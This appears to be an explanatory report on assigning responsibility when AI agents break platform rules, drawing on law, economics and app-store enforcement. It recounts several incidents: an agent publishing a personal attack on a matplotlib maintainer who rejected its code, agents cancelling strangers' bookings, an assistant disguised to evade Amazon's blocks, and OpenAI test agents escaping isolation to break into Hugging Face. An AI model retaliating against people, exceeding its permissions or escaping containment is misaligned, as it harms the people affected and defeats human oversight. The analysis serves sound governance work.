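The platform can also search its own logs for other agents that behave the same way. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 agents on one model have tried to cancel strangers' bookings, but only 2 of the 1,000 on another. The first model probably has a fault. But if all 40 agents belong to one operator, that operator's settings are the more likely cause. The comparison depends on operators truthfully declaring which model they use. How to tell whether an incident will recur in other agents is an open research question, according to Pustozerova and colleagues, so the platform should keep checking even if the first search finds nothing.

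### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a code change on GitHub to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Matplotlib requires a human who understands the change to take part in any new contribution, and Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal. The agent then published an attack on his character, which he described in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

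GitHub's public logs were good enough for Shambaugh to reconstruct 59 hours of continuous activity by the agent and find that it had published the attack eight hours in. He reported this in a later post on The Shamblog, and he asked GitHub not to delete the account. The violation was also easy to confirm, because the agent had proposed code without the required human involvement and the attack was public.

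The cause was much harder to establish. The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack, and Shambaugh published the operator's statement on The Shamblog. The operator had set up the agent with OpenClaw as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. It ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and he switched between models from several companies, so no single company saw everything it was doing. When the agent told him about comments on its code, he usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". He denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand.

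The operator also disclosed the agent's "soul document", the file that set its personality. It called the agent a "scientific programming God", told it not to stand down when it was right, and invited it to edit the file as it learned. It did not tell the agent to attack anyone, and its one firm rule was to not be an asshole or leak private information. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that he apologised, but that nobody knows why he let the agent run for six more days.

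Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the attack without its operator's instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human wrote it without an agent. Much of his evidence, such as the long hours and the speed of the writing, counts against a human author but has little bearing on whether the operator gave an order, since an agent following one would have worked just as fast. For that, Shambaugh had to rely mainly on the operator's word, the agent's comments that guidance came only afterwards, and the agent's behaviour, since it apologised and attacked nobody else. The operator had an obvious reason to play down his part, so 20% may be too low.

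If there was no order, careless configuration is the best explanation. Some lines of the soul document contain spelling mistakes that look human, while others read like AI writing, and the operator did not know when "Don't stand down" first appeared. Even if the agent wrote the combative lines, the operator had let it rewrite its own instructions with hardly any supervision.

Shambaugh gave no separate odds for a model fault or a hijacking. A model fault is plausible, because the soul document was fairly mild and a better model might not have turned it into a personal attack. The agent could also have been hijacked by planted text on Moltbook, where it had spent time, though Shambaugh reported no sign of this. An ordinary malfunction would not easily explain why the agent researched a particular person and wrote a long argument against him.

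The harm is hard to measure. Shambaugh spent hours that day writing a public reply. He thinks it worked, but The Decoder reports that about a quarter of commenters on the dispute took the agent's side. He was unusually well prepared, since he already knew how such agents worked and had removed his personal information from data brokers.

An investigator could check whether other agents would do the same by giving each of the operator's models the same soul document and the same rejection many times. A faithful test would also need the agent's memory and a record of which model was running when it wrote the attack. Such a test is probably impossible now. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the operator deleted the virtual machine and its server, which left the agent's internal structure "unrecoverable".

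A platform can reduce this risk by suspending the agent on the first day and telling the operator to preserve everything. It could also announce that if an operator destroys records after being told to keep them, the platform will assume the most serious cause that the remaining evidence supports. Otherwise a guilty operator would gain by deleting them. The rule would be fair only if the platform had made the request first. In this case, Shambaugh had asked the operator to shut the agent down, and deleting the machine was one way to comply.

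## Deciding whether the operator, the developer or the agent should answer

Knowing why an agent broke a rule narrows the choice of who should answer for it, but rarely settles the question. In the matplotlib case, the operator gave the agent, MJ Rathbun, a combative personality and hardly supervised it, several companies supplied the models, and the agent wrote the attack. A change in any of these might have prevented the attack. The choice also depends on whether the platform wants to stop the agent, correct the fault or compensate the victim, because the party that can stop the agent fastest may be unable to do the other two.

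### The case for the operator

The argument for the operator has four premises:

1. The operator controls the agent. It chooses the model, writes the instructions, grants the tools and can switch the agent off.
2. The operator benefits from what the agent does.
3. The operator accepted the platform's rules when it opened the account.
4. Whoever controls a risky activity, benefits from it and has agreed to rules about it should answer when it breaks them.

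The fourth premise is close to how people already think about machines. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* points out that we usually hold the driver responsible for what a car does, and the manufacturer only if the car fails to work as specified, such as when its brakes were badly installed. The third premise gives a platform another reason to start with the operator, because the platform may have no contract with anyone else.

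Wikipedia's bot policy makes operators responsible for their bots' edits and for repairing any damage. Before running a bot, an operator has to describe its task to a group of experienced volunteers, who usually require a short trial before they approve it. The bot edits under its own account, which must identify the operator. Administrators can block a bot that runs without approval or goes beyond its approved task. By this standard, Bryan Jacobs was responsible for TomWikiAssist's edits from the first one, even those the agent decided to make for itself.

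Wikipedia's approval policy suits agents less well than it suits older bots. Approval depends on a description of the task, and Jacobs could hardly have supplied one if the agent chose the articles itself, as it wrote. Wikipedia would have to either refuse such agents or approve them within limits, such as a maximum number of edits a day.

After Meta bought Moltbook, it introduced terms under which users agree that they are "solely responsible" for their agents' actions and omissions, according to Gizmodo's *Amid AI Agent Boom, the Tech Industry Makes It Clear*. These terms can settle who is responsible between Meta and its users, but a stranger harmed by an agent never agreed to them. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) also warn in *Regulating AI Agents* that American software companies have sometimes shifted responsibility for risks onto customers who had no practical control over those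 risks.

It is doubtful that people can control the AI agents they delegate to. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt compares AI agents to human agents, such as brokers and managers, who act for others. The person who delegates often knows less than the agent, has to leave it some discretion and cannot be sure of its loyalty. The usual remedies are to reward good work, monitor the agent and punish disloyalty. Kolt argues that these may not work on software that makes decisions people cannot interpret, at a speed and scale they cannot follow.

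An operator may be able to predict little of what an agent will do, as experiments with a vending machine show. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop in the company's office, where Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version did much better there, but at the Wall Street Journal's offices the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. Anthropic had trained the model and still did not foresee all this, so an ordinary operator would have had little chance of doing so.

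Those who would hold the operator responsible can reply that employers can't read their employees' minds either. Many legal systems still make employers pay for harm their employees cause at work, even when they supervised them carefully, because employers decide whom to hire and how much authority to give them. An operator can likewise cap an agent's spending or require the agent to get the operator's approval before deleting anything, without any insight into the model.

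This is a good reply on who should stop the agent and pay the victim, but a less convincing reason to blame an operator that took sensible precautions. It also assumes that the operator has some settings to change. An operator that can only turn a finished product on or off has little control over it.

### The case for the developer

A developer can correct a fault in every agent that runs on its model, while an operator can correct only its own agents. This difference matters under the "cheapest cost avoider" test, which the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that the law should aim to minimise the total cost of accidents and of preventing them, and that one way to do this is to make the party that could have prevented an accident at the lowest cost pay for it.

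Suppose 1,000 operators run agents on a model with a fault that causes $300 of harm per operator each year, or $300,000 in all. Each operator could install a filter for $200, or the developer could correct the model for $50,000. If the platform makes the operators answer, each will buy the filter, and together they will spend $200,000. If the developer answers, it will correct the model and prevent the same harm for a quarter of that amount. The operators could each pay the developer $50 to correct the model, but 1,000 small customers will rarely manage to organise this.

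For other faults, the operator is the cheaper avoider. Suppose one operator has given its agent a payment tool that the task doesn't need, and could remove it for $20. The developer could prevent misuse only by restricting the tool for everyone, which might cost the 1,000 operators $100 each in lost usefulness, or $100,000 in total.

A platform will seldom know these sums. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff later proposed an easier test, which is to ask who can best compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them and act on the result. For a fault in the model, this will usually be the developer, because it can test the model and receives complaints from many operators.

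Sometimes the platform should answer for an agent's misbehavior. In the gym case, it could have added an ownership check to its booking software. A platform that decides who is at fault in such cases has an incentive to overlook its own responsibility.

The main objection to holding the developer responsible is that the developer is too far removed from how the agent is used. The company that trained a model may not know that a particular agent exists, let alone what its operator has told it to do. Gardhouse and colleagues, drawing on Kolt's work, argue that a model's developer can't fully anticipate risks that arise only when somebody combines the model with particular tools and settings. They also think that other risks, such as a model reproducing sensitive data from its training, are easier to deal with in the model than in each agent.

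Developers also differ in how distant they are from their users. A developer that has published an open-weight model has no contact with its users, but one that sells access to a model over the internet can see the requests and cut a customer off. A company that runs a finished product, such as Meta's Muse, has even more control, since it decides what the agent can do and which settings customers can change. The argument for making the operator answer rests on the operator's control of the agent, but a developer like this has much of that control.

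American courts may not go as far as Calabresi's test would allow. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that if courts regard AI as socially useful, they are unlikely to impose strict liability, which would make a developer pay for harm however careful it had been. Victims would then have to prove negligence, meaning that the developer failed to take reasonable care in testing, releasing or monitoring the model. Anat Lior, another law professor, thinks the leading AI companies are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies that host or deploy the model should bear a share if their choices contributed to the harm.

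### When the party at fault cannot pay

Developers usually have more money than operators, which matters for prevention as well as compensation. Someone who can't pay for all the harm they might cause has too little reason to prevent it, because others will bear part of the loss. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the "judgment-proof problem".

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $100,000 of harm, and its operator could remove the risk for $600. The expected harm is $1,000, so the precaution is worth taking. But an operator with only $20,000 to lose expects to lose $200 (0.01 × 20,000), so it will skip the precaution. The precaution pays for itself only if the operator has at least $60,000 at stake. A platform that relies on bans has the same problem, because an operator can't lose more than its access and its deposit are worth.

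The platform could require a larger deposit or insurance. Insurance works well if the insurer can check whether operators take the precaution and charge more to those who don't. If it can't, everyone pays the same premium, and the operator again saves $600 by skipping the precaution.

Another solution is to make the developer pay whatever the operator can't. The developer would then have a reason to screen its customers and limit what untested operators can do. However, operators may have little reason to be careful if the developer always pays, so the developer should be able to recover the money from an operator at fault. This wouldn't help much with open-weight models, whose developers can't choose their customers.

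### The case for the agent

Both arguments assume that the platform can find somebody. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, which researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto published in October 2025, is mainly concerned with agents for which nobody can. Its argument is roughly this:

1. Some agents will have no owner whom anyone can identify, because the owner has died or is hiding behind shell companies.
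2. These agents can still cause harm, and society needs some way to stop them and compensate their victims.
3. An agent can hold things that others can take away, such as money, computing power or a registration.
4. So when nobody can find an owner, the agent itself should answer.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* borrows from Roman law, under which an owner could give a slave a separate fund, the *peculium*, to do business with, and was liable only up to the fund's value. A "digital peculium" would be money held in escrow, or insurance, to cover damage an agent might cause. Courts could also seize an ownerless agent's capital, as they can already seize ships. The paper even considers a version of medieval outlawry, in which businesses and other agents would refuse to deal with an agent that had lost its registration.

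An agent may be impossible to deter or blame, which is an obvious objection to penalising it. In the simulated town, Anchor kept committing crimes no matter how often it was penalised. In 2024, Jack Balkin and Ian Ayres, who helped originate the enforcement pyramid, argued that AI agents lack human-like intentions, and that the law should instead hold the people and companies behind them to objective standards of care.

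Even if penalties don't deter an agent, a fund still compensates victims and revoking the agent's registration still contains it. Some agents might also be deterred. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* cites Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein's argument that AI systems with property could be deterred because they would have something to lose. The simulated market gives this argument limited support, since its agents were instructed to maximise profit and mostly stopped colluding when fines reduced it.

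The Roman limit on the owner's liability is a more serious difficulty. Suppose an operator has $80,000 to lose and faces the same 1% risk of causing $100,000 in harm. If all its assets are at stake, it expects to lose $800 and will pay $600 for the precaution. If the law limits its liability to a $10,000 fund, it expects to lose only $100 and won't pay for the precaution. The limit would create Shavell's problem where it didn't exist before. Victims should therefore draw first on a fund in the agent's name, and the operator should be liable for the rest whenever somebody can find that operator.

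A simpler alternative is to require every agent to have an identifiable owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* considers this insufficient, partly because owners disappear and partly because they may argue that they neither controlled nor foresaw what the agent did. Legislators can disallow that argument. Disappearing owners are a real problem, but a platform can suspend an agent whose operator doesn't respond, without deciding whether the agent is to blame.

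### Amazon v. Perplexity

A dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, which makes AI search and browsing products, tested whether a platform could make a developer answer for agents that the developer's customers direct. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. The customer is both the user and, in most respects, the operator. Perplexity developed the product, and its servers also determine what the assistant should do next.

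About a year before it sued, Amazon reportedly asked Perplexity to stop using shopping agents, and Perplexity agreed but started again when it released Comet, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon blocks Perplexity from sending its AI agents to purchase goods* (2025). Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports that Amazon also alleged Perplexity had disguised its assistant as an ordinary Chrome browser. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant.

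Amazon then tried technical blocks and a letter demanding that Perplexity stop, but WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) reports that neither kept Comet out. Amazon sued on 4 November 2025. Bloomberg's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reports that Amazon's central accusation was that Perplexity committed computer fraud by not disclosing when Comet was shopping for a real person.

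Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Under the federal law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. On 9 March 2026 the district court granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order against Perplexity while the case continued. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains that the court considered Amazon's refusal decisive, even if Amazon's customers had given the assistant permission.

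On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated the injunction. It reasoned that the law applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, meaning a person or company, and held that the assistant is a tool, however advanced. It then concluded that Perplexity had not used this tool to enter Amazon's servers.

This second step depended on how Comet works. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) summarises the court's description. Comet runs on the customer's machine, where the assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site, but only the customer's browser communicates with Amazon. The court concluded that the customer accesses Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help. It distinguished an earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which a company's own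 systems had caused messages to be sent on Facebook.

Courts resolve ambiguities in criminal laws in the defendant's favour, which also counted against Amazon. The judges worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary customers criminally liable for using an assistant, and they found its evidence of harm weak. One of Amazon's complaints was that the assistant might not choose the best product or price.

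The court kept its ruling narrow: "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." It left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds, and its reasoning might not protect a company whose servers contact a site directly or that exercises more control over its agent. The court added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Ropes & Gray cites LinkedIn's dispute with hiQ to show how much such terms can matter. hiQ had largely defeated LinkedIn's hacking claim over data collection, but a court then found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction.

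Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place, as *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026) reports. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of misstating to the appeals court what its own servers do. Since the ruling depended on what those servers do, proof of a misstatement could reopen the question.

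Amazon had also begun blocking Meta's Muse the evening before, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Customers who sent Muse to shop saw a message stating that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had agreed to.

Relying on contracts is awkward because responsibility tends to fall on the customer. Amazon's customers have certainly accepted its terms, but a developer may not have. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomed the ruling. In comments on the same article, the law professor Eric Goldman asked where the ruling leaves Perplexity's users, and warned that people may incur legal liability without realising it if every site can set its own conditions.

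The court asked who entered Amazon's computers, which doesn't settle whom a platform ought to penalise. For that, Calabresi would ask who could have prevented the violation most cheaply. If the violation was the assistant's failure to identify itself, the answer is surely Perplexity, which could have added a label for all its customers. Banning those customers one by one would be slow and would punish people who had probably never thought about labels.

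Whether Amazon should be free to refuse agents that do identify themselves is a separate question. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which supported Perplexity's position on the hacking laws, called the decision "a win for user control". Amazon also has commercial reasons to prefer human shoppers, and has complained that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages. A platform should at least distinguish between rules that protect people and rules that protect its business, and reserve its harsher penalties for violations of the first kind.

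### Laws and bills on responsibility for agents

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was at fault. The law keeps operators and developers from blaming the agent, but leaves courts to divide responsibility between them. A platform could easily put the same rule in its terms of service.

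The European Union's AI Act divides duties by role. Gardhouse and colleagues distinguish the provider of a general-purpose model, the provider of a system built on it, and the deployer that uses the system. The two providers correspond to the two kinds of developer, and the deployer is roughly the operator. Most of the Act's requirements for systems apply only to those it classes as high-risk, which many agents are not. Legislators have postponed those requirements until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

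Under draft guidelines from the European Commission, a provider can't avoid the high-risk category just by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its other materials indicate that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. Anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties, though the original provider normally has to help by disclosing known limitations and failures. In both cases, responsibility depends on what a company does rather than what it calls itself. A platform could similarly treat an operator that has rewritten an agent product as the developer of the parts it changed.

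The AI Act does not specify who compensates a victim. Axios notes that a separate EU directive on product liability, which applies from 9 December 2026, will make it easier to claim compensation for harm from defective commercial software.

In the United States, Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July 2026. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, it would require large platforms to let users delegate shopping and similar activities to other companies' agents. Providers of these agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, protect users' data, keep auditable records and avoid foreseeable harm. A platform could revoke a malicious agent's access but would have to report refusals to the commission. The commission could also deregister a provider.

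The bill would give platforms a named company to act against, but it would not settle who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its instructions. If a customer asks for "a good hotel in New York" and the agent books one that costs far more than expected, the customer, the hotel, the platform and the provider could all end up paying. The bill also does not cover agents that work through the customer's own browser, as Comet does. It was still before a Senate committee when Davis Wright Tremaine described it.

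### When the developer is also the operator

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced that a large group of AI agents had broken into part of its systems. Five days later OpenAI reported that the agents were its own. They had escaped while it was testing advanced models in an environment it believed was isolated. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, later found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files and about 700 had carried out the attack, as Davis Wright Tremaine recounts.

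OpenAI had trained the models, set up the test and run the agents, so it couldn't blame a customer or a supplier. The usual difficulty of counting agents also mattered much less, because an investigator could decide who should answer for the attack without knowing which of the 1,200 agents did what, even though understanding the attack would require that detail.

A ban would have been a weak response, because the agents got in without needing Hugging Face's permission. For an intrusion this serious, a platform has to contain the agents, demand the records and take legal action. Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident, which suggests that public authorities may pursue the matter.

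When one company is both operator and developer, deciding who should answer is easier, but deciding what that company should do is not. OpenAI would have to fix both the test environment, as its operator, and the models' tendency to break out of it, as their developer. If it fixed only the environment, the next operator to make a similar mistake could face the same behaviour.

### From the cause to the party

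With the cause established, a platform can use the following order as a default:

| Cause | Who answers first | For what | Who else may answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator instruction | Operator | The violation and its harm | A user who gave the order through the operator's service |
| Careless configuration | Operator | Correcting the settings and paying for the harm | The developer, if the product's default settings were unsafe |
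| Fault in the model | Developer | Correcting the model | The operator, if it knew of the fault and kept the agent running |
| Hijacking | Whoever planted the text | The violation and its harm | An operator or developer that ignored a known weakness |
| Ordinary malfunction | Operator | Repairing the agent by a deadline | The developer, if the bug is in its product |

The table leaves out the agent because containing it does not depend on who was at fault. If nobody can find the operator, the platform can keep the agent suspended and use any deposit or fund to compensate victims.

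Hijacking is the hardest case because the person who planted the text that hijacked the agent may be impossible to identify. In that case, the operator should have to stop the agent and remove the text, but should be penalised only if it ignored a warning. The culprit may also be another customer of the platform. Davis Wright Tremaine warns that bad actors may try to get agents to make unauthorised purchases. If a seller did this through its listings, the platform could act against that seller directly.

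When two parties are at fault, dividing one penalty between them can leave both with too little reason to act. Suppose a violation costs $1,000, and the operator could prevent it for $600 or the developer could for $700. If each pays half the cost of the violation, neither will spend more than $500 on prevention, and the violation will happen again. If the operator pays the full $1,000, it will spend the $600 to prevent the next one.

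The rule for shared fault should therefore depend on how many precautions were necessary. If one precaution would have been enough, the party that could have taken it with less effort or expense answers in full. If preventing the violation required both parties to act, each answers in full for its own failure, and neither can use the other's fault as an excuse. The agent stays contained until both have corrected their failures.

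Compensation has to work differently, because a victim should recover a loss only once. The operator should pay first, since the platform can usually reach it, and then recover the developer's share from the developer. If the operator can't pay, the platform can ask the developer to, though it may need a court to compel payment.

In the gym case, the easiest precaution would have been an ownership check, which the booking platform's software lacked, so the platform should correct the software and restore the stranger's place. The platform could still bar the assistant from cancelling bookings until the assistant asked for permission first, and tell the developer what the model had done. Andrew's request was careless at most, and he had the assistant report the flaw, so penalising him would mainly discourage other users from reporting flaws.

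## Acting against a developer: what app stores show

When a platform traces a violation to a fault in an agent product, thousands of operators may be using that product, and most of their agents may behave well. The platform can act against one function, the whole product or everything the developer makes. App stores have faced this choice for years, because a company can break a rule in one app while its other apps comply. App stores call the company that publishes an app its "developer", and its role closely resembles that of an agent product's developer.

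### Google Play's measures

Google's *Enforcement Process* lists what Google Play, the main app store for Android phones, can do to an app or to the account behind it:

| Measure | Effect on the app | Effect on the developer's account |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection | The new version does not appear, but the previous one stays available | None |
| Removal | All versions disappear until the developer submits one that complies | None at first, but several removals can lead to a suspension |
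| Suspension | All versions disappear, and the developer cannot reuse the suspended file | A strike, and several strikes can lead to termination |
| Limited visibility | The app is harder to find, but a direct link still works | None |
| Limited regions | Only users in certain regions can download it | None |
| Restricted account | All the developer's apps disappear | The developer cannot publish until it has corrected every violation |
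| Termination | All the developer's apps disappear | Google also permanently suspends related accounts and closes any new ones |

One rejection or removal affects only the app. Suspension also affects the developer's account, and Google reserves it for repeated or very serious violations. An honest mistake in one app therefore does not endanger the developer's other apps, while Google can terminate the account of a developer that distributes malware. The two limits on availability are useful because they reduce an app's reach without treating its developer as an offender.

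Rejecting an update does little if the published version already has the fault, because that version stays available while the developer prepares another update. Rejection would do even less against agents, because most of them depend on a model that runs on the developer's servers, and the developer can change what they do without submitting anything for review. A platform therefore has to judge agents mainly by their actions, not by a version it once approved.

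Google also makes app developers responsible for any code they use from other companies. The same rule for agents would make operators responsible for faults in the model, even though the model's developer can usually correct them more cheaply.

### Apple's figures

Apple likewise rejects submissions, removes apps and terminates developer accounts. In 2025 it rejected 2.1 million of 9.1 million submissions, or 23%, according to Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report*. The table compares its harsher measures with the 2024 figures in AppleInsider's *Millions of apps were denied by Apple in 2024 amid fraud crackdown*:

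| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Apps removed | 82,509 | 166,899 |
| Appeals against removal | 26,224 | 26,305 |
| Apps restored after appeal | 421 | 423 |
| Developer accounts terminated | 146,747 | 193,035 |
| Accounts restored after appeal | 225 | 499 |

Apple terminated more developer accounts than it removed apps, whereas in an enforcement pyramid the harshest measure should be the rarest. Fraud explains nearly all of this, as it was the reason for 99.8% of the terminations in 2025. Apple has no reason to start with a milder penalty for fraud, and it probably closed many of these accounts before they had published anything. It also rejected more than 138,000 would-be developers that year, according to Apple (2026).

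Removals doubled, but they are an imperfect measure of developers' misconduct. Apple attributes the 72,271 removals under its design rules to a continuing clean-up of outdated apps. Removals for fraud rose from 38,315 to 90,608, which could reflect more fraud, better detection or both.

Apple restored 1.6% of the apps whose removal developers appealed in 2025, and 4.9% of the accounts (499 of 10,127). It attributes the low rates to fraud or illegality in most of these cases. That may be true, but a reluctance to admit mistakes could produce the same figures.

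Apple's *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system* is more informative about developers that want to comply. It covers 42 complaints, of which Apple rejected 37. In three of the other five, Apple had decided to terminate the developer but had not yet done so. The developers submitted detailed plans to correct their violations, and Apple reversed its decisions, restored the apps and checked that the developers followed their plans. Three cases are few, but they are a useful precedent for dealing with an agent's developer.

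### Fortnite and the Unreal Engine

Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, objected to Apple's 30% commission on purchases inside apps. On 13 August 2020, Epic activated hidden code in Fortnite that let players pay Epic directly, which broke Apple's rules. Apple removed the game the same day. The next day, Apple told Epic that it would also revoke Epic's access to its developer tools. This would have stopped updates to the Unreal Engine, graphics software that other companies use to build their own games. Those companies ranged from small studios to Microsoft, and some people used the engine for architecture, film or medical training.

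In *Epic Games, Inc. vs. Apple Inc* (2020), the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on 24 August that Apple could keep Fortnite out of its store, but temporarily barred it from acting against Epic's affiliates, including the one that ran the Unreal Engine. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers reasoned that Epic had caused its own losses on Fortnite and could end them by switching off the code. The Unreal Engine belonged to a Swiss affiliate that had separate contracts and appeared not to have broken them. She also reasoned that other studios might abandon projects while the engine had no support, and that a win for Epic would come too late to save those projects. Epic and Apple were free to sue each other, she wrote, "but their dispute should not create havoc to bystanders".

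This was an emergency order, made eleven days after the dispute began. After a full trial in 2021, the same court held that Apple's contracts did allow it to terminate Epic's affiliates at its discretion. The case therefore doesn't establish that a platform has to spare bystanders, but the judge's reasons for sparing them are still good.

A model that runs thousands of well-behaved agents is in a similar position to the Unreal Engine. Suppose 5,000 operators use such a model on a booking platform, and a fault in the model makes some agents cancel strangers' bookings, causing $12,000 of harm a week. Suspending every agent on the model would cost each operator $50 a week, or $250,000 in all. Blocking only cancellations would prevent the same harm and cost each operator $2 a week, or $10,000 in all. Suspending the model would make sense only if the platform could not isolate the fault and the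 harm exceeded $250,000 a week.

The comparison is imperfect because the Unreal Engine had broken no rule, whereas a faulty model causes the violations. The developer therefore has a weaker claim to protection than Epic's affiliate had, but its customers have as strong a claim as the studios did. Epic's loss was also self-inflicted, which is not true of every developer's. A developer that refuses to label its agents can probably comply in a day, but correcting a model's tendency to evade booking limits may take months, even for a developer that is trying hard.

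### Apple, Google and Grok

In January 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. Three US senators urged Apple and Google to remove Grok and X, Musk's social network, from their app stores. *Wyden, Markey and Luján Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, published by Senator Wyden's office, quotes their letter, which called X's response negligent "at best". The senators also complained that Apple and Google had been much quicker to remove other apps.

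Apple removed neither X nor Grok, but it did act in private. In April, NBC News obtained a letter about this from Apple to the senators, which MacTech's *Apple threatened to remove Grok from the App Store over sexualized deepfakes* (2026) quotes. Apple reviewed new versions of both apps and decided that X had largely resolved its violations but that Grok had not. It rejected Grok's update and warned that it might remove the app. Apple approved a second submission, according to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*. Both apps also stayed on Google Play, though much less seems to be public about what Google asked of their developers.

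Apple demanded a correction, threatened something worse when the first attempt fell short, and stopped once it was satisfied, which is close to responsive regulation. xAI made changes, but politicians and users were also pressuring the company, so it is hard to tell how much Apple's threat contributed. Grok stayed in the store throughout.

heise online's *Grok allegedly close to App Store expulsion* recounts a suspicion that Apple and Google go easy on rich developers with large audiences. Apple terminated an average of 529 developer accounts a day in 2025, while xAI got a second chance to fix Grok. Part of this difference is justified, because a fraudster intends the violation whereas an established company can usually correct a fault, and removing a popular app affects many more innocent users. But a store also loses more by removing a popular app, and it may be lenient for that reason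 alone.

Apple kept the threat secret, so outsiders could not check whether it would have treated a small developer with the same fault the same way, and other developers could not learn from the case. A platform can negotiate privately and still publish the fault, the deadline and the outcome once the case is over.

Apple's threat to remove the entire app over one function was also harder to carry out because it was severe. The threat would have been more believable if Apple could have switched off Grok's image generator and left the chatbot running. A platform on which agents act can often block one kind of action and allow others, because it controls which actions its service accepts.

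### Blocks on outside agents in autumn 2026

By autumn 2026, some businesses were blocking entire agent products. Yelp told TechCrunch in October that it admitted only agents that paid for its data licensing programme. Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026), quoting The Verge, reports that Delta Air Lines prevented agents from booking tickets and that users found their agents no longer worked on Cars.com or Amtrak. However, Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy let Meta's Muse shop on their sites, and Shopify opened its network of online shops to agents. Retailers were still divided in November, according to Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026).

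The most prominent case was Amazon's block on Muse, Meta's AI assistant. Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency. Amazon complained that Muse captured customers' login details and shopped without disclosing that it was an agent or that Meta was behind it. It also argued that companies offering to buy things for customers should respect a shop's decision not to take part.

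Meta had said that Muse could not read a user's password, which Meta kept in separate secure storage. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) finds that this partly conflicts with Amazon's account. Both accounts may be right, since Meta's systems can hold a password that the model never reads. Amazon may still reasonably object to Meta holding it at all. Meta also argues that a shop that turns away a personal agent turns away the customer using it, according to Neely's *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)* (2026).

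Amazon also has commercial reasons to block agents. It earned $68 billion from advertising in the previous year, about a tenth of its revenue. An agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable product makes sponsored listings less valuable. Amazon's own shopping assistants also compete with Muse.

American banks have a stronger security case for blocking outside agents, because an agent's mistake could cost a customer their savings. Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026) reports that some customers had given agents their passwords, and that some agents seemed to have attempted actions their users did not request. JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, called outside agents "just too risky". Bank of America is restricting agents until it works out who is liable for the payments they authorise, and wants a person to approve any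 money leaving an account.

Yet banks also profit when customers leave money in accounts that pay little interest. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that banks have told regulators that agents could move idle deposits into products with better returns. A customer with $10,000 in an account that pays nothing would gain $400 a year by moving it to one that pays 4%, and the bank would lose a cheap source of funds. Charles Schwab's chief executive, Richard Wurster, said that his company wanted control over "the experience" as well as authentication, though only authentication is a security concern.

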